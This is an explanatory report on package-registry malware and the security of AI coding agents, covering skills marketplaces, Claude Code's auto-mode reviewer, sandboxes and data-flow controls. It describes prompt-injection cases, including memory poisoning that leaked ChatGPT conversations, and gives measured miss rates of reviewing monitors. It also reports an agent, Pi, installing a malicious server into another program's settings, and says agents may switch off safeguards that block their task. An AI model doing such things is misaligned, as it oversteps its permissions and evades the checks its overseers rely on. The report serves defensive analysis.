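npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, no longer runs a dependency's installation scripts unless the developer has allowed them. GitHub (2026) had warned that this would break some existing projects, because legitimate packages use scripts to prepare code for a particular computer.

ChainDrop relied on an installation script and still spread four weeks later, presumably because many developers and build systems had not yet upgraded. Other attackers had already bypassed the new default. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified malware in the AsyncAPI packages that ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking installation scripts did not stop it.

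An OpenClaw plugin followed the same pattern in September. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that attackers put a worm into a memory plugin on npm and a related package on PyPI. The worm ran when the user started OpenClaw. It searched for credentials, including those for npm, GitHub and cloud services, and could publish infected packages on both registries. Researchers confirmed only those two infected packages and found no sign of further spread.

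| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Work for the person installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Use of a stolen password | Phishing of one-time codes | None |
| Trusted publishing | Use of an old stolen token | Takeover of the project's repository | None |
| Signed origin | A release from outside the usual build system | Malware that goes through that system | None if the installer checks it, otherwise checking |
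| Quarantine | Further downloads | Copies already installed | None before an attack, but victims have to clean up |
| Lockfile | Unexpected new versions | A version that was malicious when locked | Creating and updating the file |
| Waiting period | Malware that someone finds quickly | Malware that stays hidden | None where it is the default |
| Script limits | Malware that runs during installation | Malware that runs during use | Upgrading, and approving any scripts a project needs |

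### Who pays for the checks

PyPI handles about 13 billion requests a day. PyPI (2026) reports that one and a half full-time employees cover its new features, security reports and maintenance, and one more answers support requests. Companies donate most of the computing, and the operators worry about losing a large sponsor.

In 2023, Amazon Web Services gave $144,000 to create a post for a security engineer. PyPI credits that post, which another fund now pays for, with getting malware removed in hours "instead of whenever a volunteer has a spare moment". Anthropic has since promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years. Part of the money will go towards tools that check every upload automatically, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*.

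A volunteer agent project that opens a marketplace takes on similar work, and it would be unrealistic to expect removals within hours if nobody is paid to do them. But even a small project could copy waiting periods, lockfiles and script limits, because these are installer features that cost much less to maintain than a team of reviewers.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, can't claim the same lack of money. Companies that build products on free registries could also contribute more. OpenSSF wants these companies to pay while individuals keep free access.

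### The case for open publication

Human review of every package would be very expensive. Apple's reviewers have roughly nine minutes per app submission. At that pace, npm would need about 560 people reviewing packages for eight hours every day of the year. These reviewers might well have approved event-stream anyway, since its harmful code was encrypted and did nothing outside Copay.

Review would also delay repairs to vulnerable packages and discourage people who publish something small in case it helps a stranger. PyPI gains nearly 900 packages a day, and it would probably gain far fewer if each one needed approval before publication. A registry that reviewed packages could refuse them for commercial or political reasons, as has happened with phone apps.

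Openness also benefits security because anyone can download and examine a package. Outside researchers caught the TanStack malware this way in 20 minutes.

These are convincing reasons to let anyone publish, but open publication doesn't require every new version to reach thousands of computers within minutes. The registries have kept publication open while making accounts harder to steal and slowing the spread of new versions. An agent marketplace could do the same without deciding in advance who deserves to be listed.

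### Skills, and agents that install packages

Some of these measures would need little change to work for skills. A marketplace could require two-factor login from publishers, and a platform could wait a few days before installing an update. The wait would help only if someone examined the new version in the meantime. It would do little to protect users of a remote MCP server, because they never install its updates.

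A signed record of origin would prove which account published a skill but wouldn't show whether its instructions are harmful. The account behind 314 malicious skills on ClawHub could have signed all of them. A signed record would be more useful against attackers who impersonate a well-known company or take over its account, unless they could also use the company's build system.

Limits on installation scripts are easier to get around with a skill, because written instructions can serve the same purpose as a script. The malicious "Yahoo Finance" skill contained instructions for users to download and run a program. An agent with command-line access might follow them itself, and npm 12 would have no installation script to block.

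Agents also install ordinary packages while working on something else. A user who asks for a chart may never learn that the agent fetched a plotting library and thirty dependencies to draw it. PyPI's operators say that package repositories relied on the assumption that a human would decide when to install something, which they call "well past its expiration". An agent that can run commands could approve an installation script or switch off a waiting period if either blocked its task. The developer's settings would then protect the user only if the platform stopped the agent from changing them.

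## Protections that do not depend on the user's judgement

A platform can enforce some limits even if the user does not read a prompt or understand a shell command. Some of these limits work without set-up, while others need someone to decide in advance what the agent may do.

### Settings that a project cannot change

Claude Code reads its settings from several files, one of which can come with a downloaded project. An attacker could try to use that file to turn off the approval prompts. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code ignores a project's file if it selects auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, or the mode that skips permission checks.

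This barely inconveniences users, since they can still select either mode themselves. But a project can select some of the other modes for terminal sessions, overriding the user's own default. In one of those modes, Claude edits and deletes files in the project folder without asking. The folder usually contains little besides the project, so the danger is smaller, but someone could still lose unsaved work.

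### Automatic review in Claude Code

At launch, developers had to turn on auto mode with a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, except for users who had already chosen another mode. Non-interactive sessions start in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

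In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
2. It allows the agent to read files and make most edits inside the project folder without review.
3. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewing model.
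4. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and the text that tools return. Hidden instructions in a calendar event therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. If those instructions trick Claude into uploading a password file, the reviewer sees a request to sort out a calendar, followed by an unrelated upload. A separate scan checks incoming text for hidden instructions and warns Claude about them.

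Anthropic has published several measurements of the reviewer, but the least favourable test comes from another source. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% | Not measured |
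| 52 real cases of Claude going beyond its instructions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Experiment described by BestHub | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The paid testers missed 86.4% of the same dangerous commands, so auto mode did far better on that test.

The 17% figure is more relevant to everyday mistakes, but it reflects only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

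Some of the misses in BestHub's figures were actions that never reached the reviewer, such as edits inside the project folder. Among the actions that should have reached it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The experiment used an older model, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. But the gap between 17% and 70% suggests the reviewer's reliability depends heavily on the kind of task.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a reviewer can block more harmless actions than harmful ones, because harmless actions are far more common. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer with Anthropic's published rates would block about four harmless actions for each harmful one it stopped. These mistaken blocks are tolerable because Claude can usually find another way to do the task.

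Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference. In outside tests of deliberate attempts to get past the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

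Auto mode may add less protection against prompt injection than its test results suggest. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 72 planted attacks, each tried ten times, succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks turned off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in that test.

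The review delays some actions, and some business customers pay for the extra computing. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking questions, so the user has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to upload the code. But Claude Code can lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation, so only a written "deny" rule is certain to last.

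The reviewer also checks only Claude's actions, not what other programs do once they are running. In TrustFall, the malicious server started as soon as the user trusted the folder, before Claude had done anything. When Claude runs a skill's script, the reviewer may see only the command that starts it.

### Sandboxes and their defaults

A sandbox can limit the script itself. The platform gives the operating system a list of the files and network addresses the script may use, and the operating system blocks access to everything else.

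OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default, though its documents could easily confuse someone about this. The sample settings in *Configuration — agent sandboxing* show the mode "non-main", which sandboxes every conversation except the main one. But a comment beside that setting gives "off" as the default, and OpenClaw confirms this on another page.

| Product | Sandbox on by default? | What it covers |
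|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No | Commands and file tools |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | No | Shell commands |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Yes | The whole session |
| Claude Cowork | Yes | Shell commands, but not MCP servers bundled with plugins |
| Docker's sandboxes for agents | Yes, if the user starts the agent in one | The agent and what it runs |

OpenClaw's sandbox is strict once someone turns it on. Its default settings block access to the network and the agent's usual workspace. But the Gateway and the plugins that run inside it stay outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* also describes a setting that lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox.

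Claude Code users turn on the local sandbox by typing `/sandbox`. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox, according to Anthropic. A user who misses the warning could wrongly think they are protected. In Anthropic's cloud, each session runs in its own virtual machine with limited network access, and the user's main GitHub credentials never enter it. This setup requires much less of the user, but it doesn't suit tasks that need files or programs on the user's own computer.

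Network access is often the hardest part to configure, because an agent needs it to check email or download a package, but with unlimited access it can send stolen files anywhere. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a setup that blocks outgoing traffic except to allowed addresses. The user or an administrator then has to maintain the list of addresses, and an attacker who can receive data at one of them can still use it to steal data.

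### What happened when one researcher added controls

In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested four controls on Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The July study used 23 basic tests, with both agents set to allow all actions. Gore scored each test as one, half or zero points, then repeated the tests with the controls on.

| Control | Claude Code before | Claude Code after | Codex before | Codex after |
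|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hostile text | 66.7% | 66.7% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Skill scanner | 58.3% | 100% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Ban on deleting files by command | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sandbox | 58.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| All tests | 60.9% | 87.0% | 45.7% | 69.6% |

The filter reacted in only one of the nine tests designed for it. It also wrongly identified the skill scanner as a prompt injection and stopped it from working, so Gore had to turn the filter off for the other tests. The sandbox's network limits conflicted with Codex's own network software, and Gore couldn't resolve the conflict. Both problems would be hard for a home user to diagnose.

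Tests with the skill scanner took between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without it. That delay is acceptable for an occasional installation, but a platform couldn't impose it on every action.

Gore then packaged the three successful controls with Pi, a small open-source agent, so a developer could install everything with one command. The package scored 100% on the tests for those three controls but still only 44.4% on hostile text, for which it had no filter.

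These results show that the controls can work, but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker. The tests were simple, and the scores imply that only two of them covered file deletion.

One unplanned result is a good argument for sandboxing. Gore asked Pi, running without the added controls, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so it searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. Claude Code's rules about its own settings may not stop a different program from editing the settings files, but a sandbox that kept Pi out of Claude Code's folder would have prevented this installation.

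### Capabilities enforced while a skill runs

A sandbox that suits one skill may be too loose for another. A travel skill has to contact airlines, whereas a skill for resizing pictures needs one folder and no network access. The platform could set different limits for each skill if skills declared what access they needed.

Skills can already list the tools they use, but Li and colleagues found that the standard doesn't require platforms to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when deciding whether to permit a tool, but Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it, so the same skill can have more access in an application built with that kit. Users therefore can't rely on the list as a limit on what a skill can access.

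Li and colleagues suggest choosing a sandbox for each skill based on the access it declares. Skill authors would have more to write, and a malicious author could declare more access than the skill needs. Someone would then have to notice, for example, that a picture resizer had requested access to the user's email. Enforcement would at least make the excessive request visible and block any access the author did not declare.

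Even a correct declaration can be too broad for a particular task. Suppose a skill writes a report and emails it to a client. A malicious version also emails the user's passwords to the same address, where the attacker can read them. The skill has permission to send email, and the address is on the approved list, so neither check would stop it.

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tests a way to check what a skill sends over the network. Before the agent starts, the software records who should receive the result, what a valid result looks like and how much the agent may send. A language model reads the skill and turns these requirements into a "ticket" for the task. The software rejects any ticket that would allow more than the existing permissions. While the skill runs, a gate on the network connection checks each outgoing message against the ticket. The gate uses ordinary code instead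 of a model, so the skill's instructions can't override its checks.

In the November study, the researchers ran malicious and harmless versions of published skills on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, another open-source agent:

| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed list of permitted addresses | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% |

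In a further test on Claude Code, the rival defence SkillGuard let through 22.2% of attack runs, while RuntimeTickets let through none. SkillGuard checked the type of command an agent ran, but not where the command sent the data.

The zeros are impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers specified the correct recipient and the form of the result for every task, and the gate could read what the agent was supposed to send. The reported significance levels suggest that the agents attempted only a few attacks under each defence, so the true miss rate could be well above zero. The gate covers only data leaving through the network, so stopping a skill from deleting the user's files would require a different control.

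RuntimeTickets requires little from a user whose request already contains the details, such as "send this report to my accountant". But a request like "sort out my calendar" doesn't specify whom the agent may contact, so the software would have to guess or ask the user.

### Rules on where data may flow

Another approach, information-flow control, restricts data according to where it came from. The platform labels each piece of data and keeps the label as the agent uses it. A rule might prevent text from strangers from triggering a shell command, or private files from being sent to an unknown address.

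*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT that either of two rules could have stopped. A hostile document or website planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations. ChatGPT's Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker, hidden in the web address of an invisible image. One rule could have stopped outside text from changing the memory, and the other could have stopped private conversations from going to an unfamiliar server. Neither would have required the user to spot the hidden instructions.

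The labels are hard to maintain because a language model mixes everything in its context. If Claude reads a stranger's invitation and then writes an email, the platform can't easily tell which words the invitation influenced. It can safely treat the whole email as untrusted, but then one invitation could restrict everything the agent does for the rest of the session.

Claude Code uses a weaker form of separation for web pages. Anthropic says that for most pages, a separate model call reads the page and Claude receives only its answer. This keeps the raw text away from the agent that can run commands, though a harmful instruction might survive in the answer. Auto mode's reviewer also checks whether code or secrets are going to a public, private or trusted destination. A model makes that decision, so it can make mistakes that a fixed rule can't.

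### Why organisations gain more

A company can have one person set these controls for everyone. With Claude Code's managed settings, an administrator can choose the starting mode, turn off auto mode, ban particular actions and restrict which MCP servers run. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Ten hours spent preparing such a policy would come to about one minute per employee.

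Administrators can also supply information that the platform lacks. By default, auto mode treats everything outside the project and its linked code repositories as external, so it may block a routine upload to a company's own storage. Anthropic lets organisations list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust, which reduces these mistakes. A company can also connect OpenClaw's settings check to an alarm that warns staff when something changes.

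A home user can change many of the same settings, but has no one else to choose them or notice when one stops working, so the platform's defaults usually determine how well that person is protected. OpenClaw's choice to leave its sandbox off by default is therefore more serious for a home user than for a company that will configure it anyway. A package like Gore's could help by supplying ready-made settings, though the user would have to trust whoever made it.

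### What the controls can get wrong

Each of these controls limits the capabilities that people install agents for. A document skill may need to read files across the disk, and a sandbox that permits this offers little protection. Auto mode's reviewer should never approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks, so someone with a good reason to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

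This argument is strong against limits that users can't change, but weaker against defaults, which an experienced user can loosen for a task that needs more access. How much usefulness a control takes away also depends on how well it fits the task. In the RuntimeTickets experiment, agents delivered the right result in 68.4% of harmless runs with the gate and 66.7% without it, so the gate didn't noticeably reduce their usefulness.

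A platform can enforce a policy perfectly and still do something the user didn't want. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, because people give agents vague instructions and change their minds as they go. If someone says "cancel my job" and the agent finds three similar jobs on a shared computer, a sandbox can't determine which one they meant. Auto mode's reviewer would ideally block a guess, but its misses often involve this kind of uncertain permission. Before an action that can't be undone, it is still worth interrupting the user to ask what they want.

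A serious objection to automatic review is that Anthropic's American terms still make users responsible for what the agent does, even though they no longer approve most of its actions. When a user approved a harmful command, Anthropic could at least cite that approval. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies the agent, the reviewer and the default setting, and the user may never see the command. A weakness in the reviewer could also affect every user at once, whereas individual users make different mistakes.

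On the available evidence, manual approval is no safer, and most people would suffer less harm with the reviewer than without it. But Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", so it is unclear whether the company would treat an action the reviewer missed as a vulnerability or as a known limit of the product. A sandbox failure is easier to classify. If a program opens a file that the sandbox was supposed to block, the sandbox has failed, whatever the user understood.
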